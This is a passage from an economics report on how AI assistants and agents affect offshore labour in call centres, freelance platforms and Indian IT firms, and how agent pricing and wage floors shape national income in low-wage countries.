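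Low wages also gave firms less reason to automate, because each automated call saved less money and set-up costs took longer to recover. The same is true of AI agents. A large call centre probably handles enough calls to recover the cost of a phone menu even at Philippine wages, which may be why menus spread in both countries. But a tool that suited only a few types of call could save enough to cover its cost in Ohio and not in Manila.

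### How clients pay for and check the work

Contractors have traditionally charged for workers' time. Philippine contractors typically bill $12 to $16 for each hour a customer service worker works, according to the advisory firm PITON-Global, cited in *AI Pushes Philippine BPO Industry Beyond Hourly Billing* (Ammachchi, 2026).

A contractor that bills by the hour has a reason not to automate. Suppose it charges a client $14 an hour for each of 100 workers, and software would let 80 do the same job. The client's bill would fall from $1,400 to $1,120 an hour. If the contractor keeps 15 percent of revenue as profit, about the margin in the 2021 official survey, its profit would fall from $210 to $168 an hour, and it would still have to pay for the software. A company that runs its own centre, known as a captive centre, keeps the whole saving, so captive centres should automate sooner than contractors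 paying the same wages.

Billing also affects which hourly rate to compare with the agent's break-even wage, which was $8.75 in the earlier example. A client paying the contractor $14 an hour would gain by switching to the agent, but the contractor would lose by using it because its workers cost only about $5.34 an hour. The gap between the client's rate and the contractor's labor cost may be smaller than this, since revenue per worker in the official survey is only about $6 an hour. The advisory firm's rates may cover only the hours workers spend handling calls. At $6 an hour, the client would also lose by switching to the agent.

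Some contracts now pay for results, such as each query resolved. The contractor then keeps what it saves by automating, at least until the client negotiates a lower price. PITON-Global, which advises companies on such contracts and has an interest in promoting them, reports that one online retailer's cost per resolved query fell from $4.80 to $1.20 within six months of starting to switch to this kind of contract. NITI Aayog expects Indian IT firms to move away from billable hours.

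Clients and contractors check quality by sampling. A supervisor or quality analyst listens to a few of each worker's calls and scores them on points such as accuracy, politeness and whether the worker confirmed the caller's identity. If a worker takes 1,000 calls a month and the analyst hears five, checking takes about half a percent of the time spent on calls, compared with the 20 percent review share in the AI agent example. Sampling also misses most mistakes. If the worker gets 2 percent of calls wrong, a sample of five will include one of those calls in only about one month in ten. Managers accept this because they are judging the worker, whose habits change slowly, and because an unhappy customer can call back.

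Contractors also divide the work by difficulty. Front-line staff handle common requests from a script, and an escalation team with more knowledge or authority takes the cases they can't settle, such as a refund above a set limit. Dossani and Kenney cite a 1996 study of technical help desks in which computerised records encouraged this division. When the front line passes on a case with its full history, the escalation team can work in a different building or country.

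Staff turnover is high in call centres, where the work is repetitive and people serving American customers from Manila often work through the night. Contractors must keep recruiting and training, which adds to the cost of employing each worker. But turnover also lets them cut jobs without layoffs. If a third of the staff leave each year, a contractor can shrink by a third in twelve months by not replacing them, so the first sign of automation would be fewer job advertisements.

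## What AI has done to offshore work so far

Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains why the early effects of AI might not appear in ordinary employment statistics. Companies are slower to change their permanent staff than clients are to stop hiring freelancers, and each employee does many different tasks, so AI may take over some of them without removing a job. A client who hires a freelancer for a single task, such as designing a logo, can stop hiring freelancers the next day. Records from freelance platforms are therefore a good place to start looking for these effects.

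### Freelance contracts after ChatGPT

The largest estimate of lost offshore work comes from *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026), which studies a global freelance platform from January 2022 to December 2024. Most of the platform's clients are in the United States, Australia and Britain, most of its workers are in developing countries, and 91 percent of transactions cross a border. Each contract lists the skills it needs, out of more than 2,700, so Betai and Chen can compare skills AI is good at with skills it is bad at.

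To score the skills, they asked a GPT model how well generative AI could do the relevant tasks with minimal human help, repeated the question 100 times for each skill and averaged the answers. On a scale of 0 to 10, software engineering scored 9.4, proofreading 9.1, soldering 2.9 and fashion modelling 1.9. For workers in developing countries, they then estimated an equation that can be written in simplified form as:

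log(contracts) = skill + week − 0.608 × E × P

E is the skill's score, rescaled from 0 to 1, and P is 0 before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 1 afterwards. The skill term accounts for lasting differences between skills, and the week term accounts for anything that affects all skills. The average score is 0.65, so the equation implies that contracts for the average skill fell by about a third compared with a skill AI couldn't do at all. Betai and Chen's figure is 34 percent. The numbers of buyers and active workers fell by about the same proportion. They found no effect in developed countries.

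Workers who stayed on the platform had 37 percent fewer jobs, but each job paid 41 percent more. Together, these changes imply that income fell by about 11 percent, though Betai and Chen could not distinguish the net effect from zero. The top 1 percent of workers also increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points, so the typical worker probably did worse than the average suggests.

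The average contract value can rise without anyone's rates going up. If a client used to buy a $20 proofreading job and a $200 website, and now does the proofreading with ChatGPT, the average contract rises from $110 to $200, but the web developer earns no more than before. Budgets for new job postings also rose in the exposed skills, and projects required more skills. Betai and Chen read this as evidence that clients kept the complex work for people.

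Here the losses fell on workers in low-wage countries, although a theory based on wages alone would predict that AI replaces expensive workers first. One explanation is that a chatbot costs so little per task that it undercuts almost any wage. The type of task then matters more than the worker's pay, and low-paid freelancers did a lot of simple writing, translation and coding. The client also checks the work, so low wages in Dhaka don't make checking cheaper unless the client hires a checker there.

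The 34 percent figure could be too high or too low. Several of the lowest-scoring skills involve dead products such as Google Wave and the Symbian phone system. Demand for these was probably shrinking anyway, which would make the fall in exposed skills look smaller than it was. But if clients moved spending from copywriting to less exposed work, the comparison would count the same shift as a loss in one group and a gain in the other, making the fall look larger. Demand for writing and programming might also have fallen more than demand for other work when the technology industry cut spending after 2022. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that several studies attribute part of the fall in exposed work to economic contraction.

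### Why other freelance studies find smaller losses

An earlier study of Upwork by Hui and colleagues found much smaller losses. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing services had 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025). *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports that Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for easily automated writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of the release.

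The newest study, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the job categories most exposed to AI, such as translation, fell 7 percent relative to categories with no exposure, such as music production. The gap was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters, so the effect was still growing more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

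| Study | Period after ChatGPT | What it compares | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues, in *AI and jobs* | Short term | Jobs per writer with jobs per freelancer in less affected occupations | −2% |
| Demirci and colleagues, in Hasan | Eight months | Posts for automatable work with posts for manual work | −21% |
| Betai and Chen | To December 2024 | Contracts for a skill of average exposure with contracts for an unexposed skill | −34% |
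| Siddiq and Zhang | To March 2026 | Demand for workers in the most exposed categories with demand in unexposed ones | −7% |

These percentages measure different things. Siddiq and Zhang include only people who had work in 2022 and still had a profile in March 2026, so they miss anyone who closed their account. They also measure demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, because more than half of their quarterly observations are zero. On that scale, a drop from 1 contract a quarter to 0.86 appears as a 7 percent fall, although the real loss is 14 percent. Their estimate therefore probably understates the fall, but it still makes a one-third fall look high for freelance work as a whole.

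Siddiq and Zhang also found that in exposed categories, a freelancer's education, experience and reviews became less useful for predicting who got hired, while price became slightly more useful. From April 2025 to March 2026, higher-priced workers' lead in demand over lower-priced ones shrank by 7.9 percent more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the estimate was 3.2 percent and could be due to chance.

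If AI makes the work of different freelancers more alike, a client has less reason to pay for the better one, an effect Siddiq and Zhang call commoditisation. This could help workers in low-wage countries, who can charge less than an American with the same tools, but that is an inference because Siddiq and Zhang give no results by country. Low-wage countries could have lost the simplest work to ChatGPT by 2024 and then become more competitive for some of the remaining work.

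### What American firms spent instead

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, to study what firms paid freelancers through Upwork, Fiverr, Toptal and four similar marketplaces. Despite its title, it doesn't cover payroll employees, and it has no information on where the freelancers lived.

Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of the sampled firms' total spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

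Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had barely used them. By late 2025, the most reliant firms had cut the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces by 15 percentage points relative to the least reliant, and had raised the share that went to AI companies by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that the most reliant firms spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they stopped spending on freelancers, and that the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more. The 3-cent estimate is uncertain, since 0.8 divided by 15 gives about 5 cents, and Stevens's claim of a 20- to 25-fold saving implies 4 to 5 cents.

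Whether AI costs 5 cents or 30 cents for work that would cost a dollar from an American freelancer matters a lot for low-wage workers. If a Filipino freelancer would do the same job for 20 cents, AI at 5 cents costs a quarter as much, so the low wage gives no protection. At 30 cents, the Filipino freelancer is the cheapest option.

Neither figure includes the time the firm's own staff spent writing instructions and checking results, which is the review share in the break-even formula. Stevens acknowledges that the data also leave out the cost of engineers and infrastructure. The full cost of replacing a freelancer is therefore higher than 3 or 5 cents, and may be much higher for work that needs careful checking.

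The comparison between firms has another weakness. Stevens chose the most reliant group because its firms spent an unusually large share of their money on freelancers in one quarter of 2022, and unusually large shares tend to fall back anyway. This group's freelance spending had also been unusually high in late 2021, which supports that worry. Across the whole sample, AI's share rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the AI spending can't have replaced spending on freelancers.

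### What freelancers in Bangladesh describe

Hasan, a former freelancer, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work. Sixteen, including thirteen of those who used it, said it was replacing freelance work.

One freelancer described an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but said people were now charging one to three dollars. This freelancer blamed newcomers who underbid first, and then AI and template websites such as Canva. Another, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said that clients offered less and explained that they could do the work with AI too. AI can therefore lower pay even when the client never uses it. Hasan calls this an adoption bind, because each worker uses AI to keep up while competitors and clients with the same tools push prices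 down.

The interviews also show AI creating some work. According to one web developer, clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI tools, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. This is oversight work in a low-wage country, although neither clients nor developers would call it that. It goes to experienced people, while an app developer said that beginners were finding things harder.

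Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly. Most of the 30 were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups, and their accounts of what clients thought are second-hand. The interviews show how prices can fall but not how often they do.

### An AI assistant for staff in the Philippines

The best evidence that AI makes offshore workers more productive comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), which studied 5,172 customer support workers for a large American business software company. Some worked for outsourcing contractors, and about 80 percent were in the Philippines. They answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat, in sessions that averaged 40 minutes.

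The company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and its developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training it. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions and followed about 38 percent of them. Most of the rollout happened between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Workers on the same team got access at different times, because only two people ran the workers' training sessions and the company had a limited budget. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare workers who had the tool with similar workers who didn't yet.

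Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, up 0.30 from an average of 1.97. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent. The most skilled saw no significant change in speed overall, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New workers with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. A small randomised trial before the main rollout found similar gains.

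When the software failed, workers who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than they had before getting it, especially those who had followed its advice closely. Customers were also more polite, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25 percent.

The assistant also lowered turnover among workers with less than six months' experience, from 25 percent to about 15 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about this result, because managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay. If the result holds, the assistant would save contractors some of the constant recruiting and training described above.

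For a Filipino worker who costs $5.34 an hour, the productivity gain lowers the cost of a resolved chat from about $2.71 to $2.35. For an American worker who costs $28 an hour, the cost falls from about $14.20 to $12.30. The assistant saves more than five times as much per chat when the worker is American, but the company still bought it for a mostly Filipino workforce. Low wages do make the Filipino workers harder for a future agent to undercut, since it would have to resolve a chat for less than $2.35.

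AI assistance may also make it easier to send work abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used another language model to score the workers' English fluency, which improved more in the Philippines than in the United States. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's terms, the assistant lowered the extra cost of doing the task at a distance. That would give an American company more reason to hire in the Philippines, although the study doesn't cover where the company it examined hired afterwards.

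Employers may need fewer workers when each one is more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. It would have needed about 15 percent more problems from customers to keep everyone employed. Customers might bring that many if help became quicker and better, since long waits put people off asking.

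A newer and larger test, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), supports the main result. In this randomised experiment on Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, an AI assistant helped customer service staff respond faster and get higher ratings, and staff with the lowest ratings gained the most. Guanzon's *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (2026) reports similar benefits in the Philippines, where outsourcing staff in Davao use AI to answer faster, fix their grammar and cope with heavy workloads, but worry that it will eventually replace them.

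Neither assistant could resolve a customer's problem alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a tool that a worker had to supervise message by message, years before companies could buy agents that look up an order, issue a refund and close the case. Their study measured the effects of AI that helps clerks, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a company no longer needs a clerk for most queries.

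### Fewer call-centre workers worldwide, more in the Philippines

Global call-centre employment in 2026 was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after rising in every previous quarter since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

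In the Philippines, by contrast, contact-centre employment grew from 1.62 million workers in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to the country's contact-centre association, which expects 1.73 million in 2026 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). Revenue grew by 6.9 percent, so revenue per worker rose by about 3 percent.

A 5.3 percent fall in contact-centre jobs worldwide and a gain in the Philippines can both be right because the Philippines is a small part of the total. The research firm Cavell estimates that the world had 15.3 million human contact-centre agents in 2025, according to HCAMag's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. A fall of 5.3 percent from that total is more than 800,000 jobs, and the Philippine gain of 60,000 in 2025 would offset about 7 percent of it.

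Work could also be moving from rich countries to the Philippines while the total shrinks. Suppose an American retailer has 100 clerks in Ohio and 50 in Manila. It uses AI for the easy queries, cuts 50 jobs in Ohio, and hires 20 more people in Manila to help with the rest. Its workforce falls from 150 to 120, while its Manila staff grows from 50 to 70.

The fact that rich countries lost jobs first doesn't prove that companies are moving work abroad. The same thing would happen if companies replaced their most expensive workers first, as the break-even wage predicts, and sent nothing abroad. To tell which is happening, researchers would need to know whether the companies that cut jobs at home were the ones hiring in Manila.

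The two counts also cover different work. The Philippine association counts back-office services such as accounting, human resources and content moderation as well as customer support, so phone and chat jobs could be growing more slowly than the total, or shrinking, without the association's figure falling. Its members also benefit when the industry appears to be growing, while Revelio Labs is a private company making estimates for the whole world.

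Revelio Labs has more direct evidence on middle-income countries as a group. Call-centre employment there grew in line with other office work before ChatGPT, but has since stalled or declined while other white-collar work has kept growing. A general slump in those countries is therefore an unlikely cause, but the change could still be due to something other than AI that affects call centres in particular, such as foreign clients cutting costs or demand returning to normal after the pandemic.

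Of the people in middle-income countries who leave call centres for another occupation, 10.8 percent move to technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Falling unemployment, which Torsten Slok points to, is too broad a measure to settle the question. According to Rogelberg, the rate fell from 9 to about 5 percent in the Philippines between 2021 and July 2026, and from about 7 to 6 percent in India. But 2021 was a pandemic year, so some recovery was likely with or without AI. Outsourcing also employs only about 3.8 percent of Philippine workers. If a tenth of those outsourcing workers lost their jobs and found no other work, unemployment would rise by less than half a percentage point, which the recovery could easily hide.

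Slok attributes the growth in call-centre jobs to the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper leads people to use more of it. But employment rises only if the number of queries that human workers handle grows faster than the output of each worker, and Slok's figures don't show whether it has.

### Slower hiring at Indian IT companies

AI has become good at the programming and maintenance work that India's large IT companies sell. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* compares 13 listed companies before and after ChatGPT. Annual staff growth fell from 8.3 to 3.1 percent at the companies whose work is most exposed to AI. It stayed near 7.7 percent at companies that mainly do engineering and research for clients, where AI can do less.

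With this change, a company with 200,000 employees would add about 6,200 people a year instead of 16,600. The highly exposed companies still grew on average, so this is evidence of slower hiring rather than mass replacement. A slowdown like this mostly hurts graduates who would otherwise have been hired.

The study's statistical estimates are weaker than the simple comparison. Across all 13 companies, those with one standard deviation more exposed work had net hiring only 0.4 percentage points lower after 2022, a difference that could easily be chance. With only the better-quality headcount data, the difference is 3.9 points and statistically significant. Revenue per worker rose about 7.5 percent more at the exposed companies, but that estimate is also imprecise.

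Something other than AI could explain the gap. The companies most exposed to AI also do the routine maintenance and support that clients may cut first to save money, while engineering projects may have held up better. The data also leave out the captive centres that foreign companies run in India. If a bank in New York replaced an Indian contractor by hiring the same programmers itself, the contractor's hiring would slow without India losing any jobs.

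The data end with the financial year 2025, so they cover chatbots and early coding assistants but not the coding agents of 2026.

### Companies that expect agents to cut support jobs

Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles, adding "I need less heads," as Rogelberg reports. Salesforce sells AI agents, so Benioff had a commercial reason to present the cuts as proof that the agents work. The number also doesn't show whether the roles were in California or abroad.

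That gap matters because Salesforce's cuts are compatible with both predictions. If the lost jobs were American and the remaining complex cases went to lower-paid staff abroad, AI would have helped move the work offshore. If the lost jobs were in low-wage countries, low wages would have done little to protect those workers. Telling the two apart would require headcounts by country before and after the cuts, including contractors' staff working for Salesforce.

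Contractors that employ offshore staff also plan to save money with AI. TP, one of the largest call-centre operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, according to Revelio Labs. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied reduced the labour cost of each resolved chat by about 13 percent, so the TaskUs estimate is roughly two to four times as large. The TP and TaskUs figures are a target and a prediction from companies that want to reassure investors, and they do not show how many offshore jobs would be lost.

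Philippine contact centres had only begun to adopt agents in 2025. Ayeng describes a survey by their association in which executives ranked generative AI first among the technologies they had adopted, followed by data analysis tools, chatbots and AI agents. They named a shortage of suitable skills as the main obstacle to using more AI, and cost as the second. Philippine job growth that year therefore shows little about how many jobs will remain once agents are common.

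Almost none of the evidence isolates the effect of AI agents. Betai and Chen's data stop in December 2024 and Stevens's in September 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a tool from 2020. Siddiq and Zhang have data up to March 2026, but they measure exposure by what language models can do in general and can't tell whether a client used a chatbot or an agent. Revelio Labs' figures are the most recent, and the steep fall in the latest quarter is consistent with agents starting to replace people, but chatbots, weaker demand or ordinary cost cutting could also have caused it.

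Forecasts have become more cautious. According to HCAMag, Cavell expects the world's human contact-centre workforce to grow to 16.8 million by 2029, but estimates that it would grow by another 1.9 million without automation. On those numbers, AI would prevent more than half of the growth, but the workforce would still expand. Revelio Labs, however, finds that it is already shrinking.

In 2022 the Philippine industry planned for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion of revenue by 2028. It now expects 1.85 million to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion of revenue. The low end of the worker forecast is below the 1.89 million people the industry employed in 2025. Jack Madrid, who heads the industry association, attributes the lower forecast to AI, changes in what clients buy and competition from other countries.

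## How wages and agent prices respond to each other

When firms replace workers with agents, both wages and agent prices can change. Suppliers can charge less for agents where wages are low, and workers who lose their jobs may accept lower pay. A firm that stops employing people for a task may later have to pay more for the agent.

### What a supplier can charge where wages are low

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a country whose firms buy AI agents from foreign suppliers. A firm won't pay more for an agent than a person would cost for the same work, and a supplier won't accept less than it costs to run the agent. They bargain over the price in between:

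P = ζ × A + (1 − ζ) × s

P is the agent's price, A is the cost of the human alternative, and s is the supplier's own cost. ζ (zeta) is the supplier's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. The supplier keeps almost all of the saving when ζ is close to 1, and the buyer does when ζ is close to 0.

The formula gives the price of finished work, so before using it a firm has to subtract checking and set-up costs from the cost of the human alternative. For the earlier one-hour task, the review share is 0.2 and the set-up cost is $4 per task. Suppose the supplier spends $2 to run the agent on that task and has a bargaining weight of 0.25 (both numbers are invented).

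| Buyer | Human alternative | Checking and set-up | Most it would pay | Agent's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian firm | $8 | $5.60 | $2.40 | $2.10 |
| US firm that can hire in India | $12 | $6.40 | $5.60 | $2.90 |
| US firm that must hire at home | $40 | $12 | $28 | $8.50 |

In the earlier example, the agent cost $3 to run everywhere and the Indian firm kept its workers. If the agent cost $2.10, the firm would switch and save 30 cents a task. If suppliers can charge different prices in different countries, low wages delay adoption only where they are below the combined cost of supplying, checking and setting up the agent. Low wages abroad also hold down the agent's price in the United States, because some American firms could hire workers in Manila or Bangalore instead.

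Competition can stop agent prices from following wages. Levy Yeyati's model caps the price at what a rival supplier would charge plus the cost of switching. If a rival's agent cost $2.20 including switching, no buyer in the table would pay more than that. A supplier that charges more in high-wage countries also has to stop American firms from buying at the Indian price, which may be hard with software sold over the internet.

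### Country prices for subscriptions and for usage

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Go, a basic subscription, for ₹399 a month in India, or a little over $4. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) reports that the plan was free for a year from November 2025 and then renews at that price. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* adds that subscribers will see adverts, so the plan also brings in advertising income. According to Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, OpenAI has offered three months at ₹99 a month to some subscribers who tried to cancel, and the offer may appear when people complain about the price and name Google's Gemini as their alternative. With that discount, OpenAI is responding to a rival's price rather than to Indian wages.

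Anthropic's prices are higher in India than in the United States. Claude Pro costs ₹2,000 a month with annual billing, according to Deccan Chronicle. That is about $21, compared with $17 in the United States. The State of AI, a technology site, reports a similar gap for the more expensive plans. The Indian prices include local tax, which explains part of the difference.

A firm running agents on thousands of queries would usually pay by the token, not at either company's subscription prices. Anthropic lists its token prices in US dollars and varies them by where the computing happens, not by where the buyer is. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens by default, and Anthropic charged 10 percent more to keep the processing in the United States.

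Some Indian firms could even pay more per token than American ones. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* describes a service, aimed at regulated industries, that processes requests on servers in India. It runs on Amazon's cloud, where Anthropic says regional processing costs 10 percent more than the global default. If that premium applies in India, a Mumbai bank that must keep its data in the country would pay more than an American firm using the global default.

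Anthropic doesn't lower its list prices for Indian firms to reflect their lower wages, so an Indian firm faces the same decision as in the earlier example, where the agent's fee was the same everywhere. Large customers may negotiate discounts, though, and other suppliers may price differently.

### When one foreign supplier sets the fees

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, consider a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. Firms in one part of the economy can replace all their low-skilled workers with it. The displaced workers move to the rest of the economy, where each extra worker adds less output, so their wages fall. The supplier can charge each firm an access fee to use the AI and a usage fee for each unit the firm produces.

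The most an AI supplier can charge depends on what a firm would pay workers if it went back to them while its rivals kept using AI. Suppose that AI replaces one hour of low-skilled work per unit of output, that firms need as much skilled labour as before, and that there is no access fee. A firm will then pay up to the low-skilled hourly wage for the AI used to make each unit. If displacing workers lowers that wage from $8 to $6, the supplier can charge only $6.

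An access fee lowers the highest usage fee that firms will accept. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges both fees and sets them as high as firms will accept, so a regulator that caps one should expect the other to rise.

Making a machine more expensive usually helps the workers it replaces, because some firms go back to hiring them. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms that use AI need no low-skilled workers, so a small increase in the price of AI brings back no jobs, but it does raise the price of the firms' products and send more money abroad. Displaced workers can therefore lose twice, first when cheap AI lowers their wages and again when the supplier raises its price. This "double harm" is most likely where skilled and low-skilled workers can easily replace each other in the rest of the economy.

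The result is theoretical, and it depends on the supplier having market power. The price war over Indian chatbot subscriptions suggests that no supplier has a monopoly there yet. Firms that have built their systems around one company's agents may have less choice.

### How far pay can fall

Lower wages also help workers keep tasks that agents could do. In the earlier example, where the break-even wage is $7.50, a worker costing $8 would lose the task and one costing $7.40 would keep it. But if the supplier can set a different price in each country, it can respond to a pay cut by lowering its fee, until it is selling the agent at cost.

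In Levy Yeyati's model, pay cannot fall below the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which people will take a job. While pay is above that level, everyone has work and displacement lowers pay. Once pay reaches it, further displacement reduces the hours of paid work instead.

Entry-level workers in Philippine outsourcing may already earn close to the legal minimum. Their pay of about ₱15,000 a month roughly equals Metro Manila's minimum wage for 22 working days. If so, cheaper AI agents would reduce hiring more than pay, unless employers moved the work to provinces with lower minimum wages. The average call-centre worker earns about a third more, which leaves more room for pay to fall.

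The clearest evidence of falling pay comes from freelancers, who have no minimum wage. Under Development, a newsletter about economic development, reports that posted hourly rates for translation on Upwork fell by more than 20 percent after ChatGPT's release. The newsletter argues that the cost of automating a job limits pay for that job even while people still do it. Bangladeshi freelancers described the same pressure on logo prices.

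Among salaried workers, the visible change is in hiring. According to Under Development, India's top IT firms hired about 600,000 graduates in the 2022 financial year and about 120,000 in 2025. The Philippine outsourcing industry added 135,000 jobs in 2023 but only 80,000 in 2025. Part of the Indian fall reflects the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The rest may mean that starting pay has reached a floor, or that employers would rather hire fewer people than offer each new group less than the last. Graduates' starting salaries, adjusted for inflation, would show more directly whether pay has stopped falling, because employers can cut real pay without announcing it by freezing salaries in rupees while prices rise.

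### When going back to people costs more

Returning to human workers can also become more expensive for firms. In Levy Yeyati's model, an industry's skills grow with the hours people work in it and fade over time. If agents take over the work, the people a firm could hire later are less productive.

Suppose a task that takes the Indian worker an hour takes a less practised worker an hour and a quarter. Having a person do the task then costs $10 instead of $8. If checking and set-up costs stay the same, the supplier in the table can raise its price from $2.10 to $2.60 when the contract is renewed.

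A single firm can't prevent this, because it employs too few people to affect the skills of a whole industry. Even if it foresees the higher price, it still saves money by buying the agent today. Athey and Scott Morton also warn that a hostile country could gain control of a dominant supplier and use it to weaken local abilities instead of to make money.

The argument fails if cheaper production expands the industry so much that people work as many hours as before. It also fails if switching to another supplier's agent would cost the firm less than returning to people, because the rival's price then limits what the current supplier can charge. Faded skills therefore cost a firm most when it would struggle to move its instructions, data and connections to another agent.

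Suppliers already raise prices after customers have started using a product. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* pricing page shows that Claude Sonnet 5 launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both prices due to rise by half after August 2026. The Vietnamese site Index.vn reports that a change in Anthropic's corporate pricing could triple the bills of teams that run Claude as a full-time worker. These changes probably weren't a response to customers' staff losing skills, because they came too soon for staff to have lost many.

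Competition may also lead suppliers that expect to charge more at renewal to offset part of the increase with an introductory discount. Levy Yeyati therefore subtracts early discounts from later payments when calculating what dependence costs a country.

### Who keeps the saving

An AI agent can save a firm money and still make the firm's country poorer. Levy Yeyati shows how this can happen in a model with three kinds of business: export industries, local services that can use agents, and work that only people can do, such as personal care.

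Suppose a Brazilian accounting firm with local clients replaces a clerk with a foreign agent. Brazil still gets the accounts, but the agent's fee goes abroad. If wages have already reached their floor, the clerk doesn't find another job. Brazil gains only if the cheaper service leads to enough extra output to cover both losses.

At the start of adoption, with Brazilian figures, domestic value added falls unless the agent's price is below about 15 percent of the worker's cost. Value added here means what the country produces minus what it pays abroad for agents, at unchanged prices. If the clerk costs $8 an hour, the accounting firm saves money at any price under $8, but domestic value added falls unless the price is below about $1.16. Under the pricing rule, a supplier with a bargaining weight above about 0.15 never charges that little, however cheap its agents are to run.

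For Brazil's export industries, the threshold is about 0.66, because an exporter that cuts its costs can sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency to pay for the agents. For Mexico, the thresholds are about 0.17 in local services and 0.45 in export industries.

A country can need large export growth to keep its national income from falling. In the model, using Levy Yeyati's figures for Brazil, if agents did half of the tasks in local services, national income would fall by about 19 percent unless output in the export industries grew by about 24 percent. People could still consume more, because local services would be cheaper. Consumption would rise by about 5 percent if the agents cost a tenth as much as the workers, but fall by about 9 percent if they cost half as much.

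These are model results that nobody has observed in Brazil. Levy Yeyati uses national accounts from 2014, before generative AI, and has no data on how many tasks agents have replaced, what they cost suppliers to run or how much bargaining power suppliers have. The model also leaves out foreign borrowing and the creation of new tasks for people. With other ways of classifying industries and measuring pay, the local-service threshold ranges from about 0.14 to 0.30.

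The wage floor matters most. If all displaced workers find other work at a lower wage, agents that save money raise value added, even in local services. In some of Levy Yeyati's comparisons, wages that start well above the floor prevent any loss of consumption. The pessimistic result therefore applies best to a country with many people out of work and little room for pay to fall.

The export threshold may be too optimistic for the Philippines. Its call centres already sell abroad, and their clients can buy agents too. Athey and Scott Morton point out that export prices may fall if the whole world adopts AI, and they name call-centre outsourcing as a trade that could shrink. In Levy Yeyati's model, once wages are at the floor, each 1 percent fall in export prices lowers Brazil's income by about 2.4 percent.

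### Would poor countries still gain from cheaper services?

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue more broadly that labour-saving technology can lower the prices of poor countries' exports. These countries sell the work of low-paid people abroad, directly or in goods such as clothing, so they can lose income from trade even if their own firms never buy an agent. Alonso and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about robots. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding as follows: better robots benefit rich countries and can reduce GDP in developing ones, especially when they replace unskilled workers.

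Cerutti and colleagues' own simulations for the International Monetary Fund give less pessimistic results. World GDP rises by between 1.3 and nearly 4 percent over ten years, depending on how much AI improves productivity. Low-income countries gain too, though advanced economies could gain more than twice as much. But the model doesn't include unemployment, so it leaves out the loss that drives Levy Yeyati's result.

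The simulations also suggest that the wage gap could narrow. AI lowers the price of services such as education and healthcare in rich countries, which could weaken their currencies against those of poorer countries. If the dollar fell by 10 percent against the peso, a Philippine call-centre worker who costs $11,100 a year would cost about $12,300, even with no change in the worker's pay in pesos.

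Cheaper services help most where nobody was being paid to provide them. Under Development describes a clinic with no doctor, whose patients could consult one through a phone. No local doctor loses a job, so the fee buys something the country didn't have. The benefit is smaller when an accounting firm replaces its clerks, because its clients already had their accounts done and the clerks' pay was part of the country's income.

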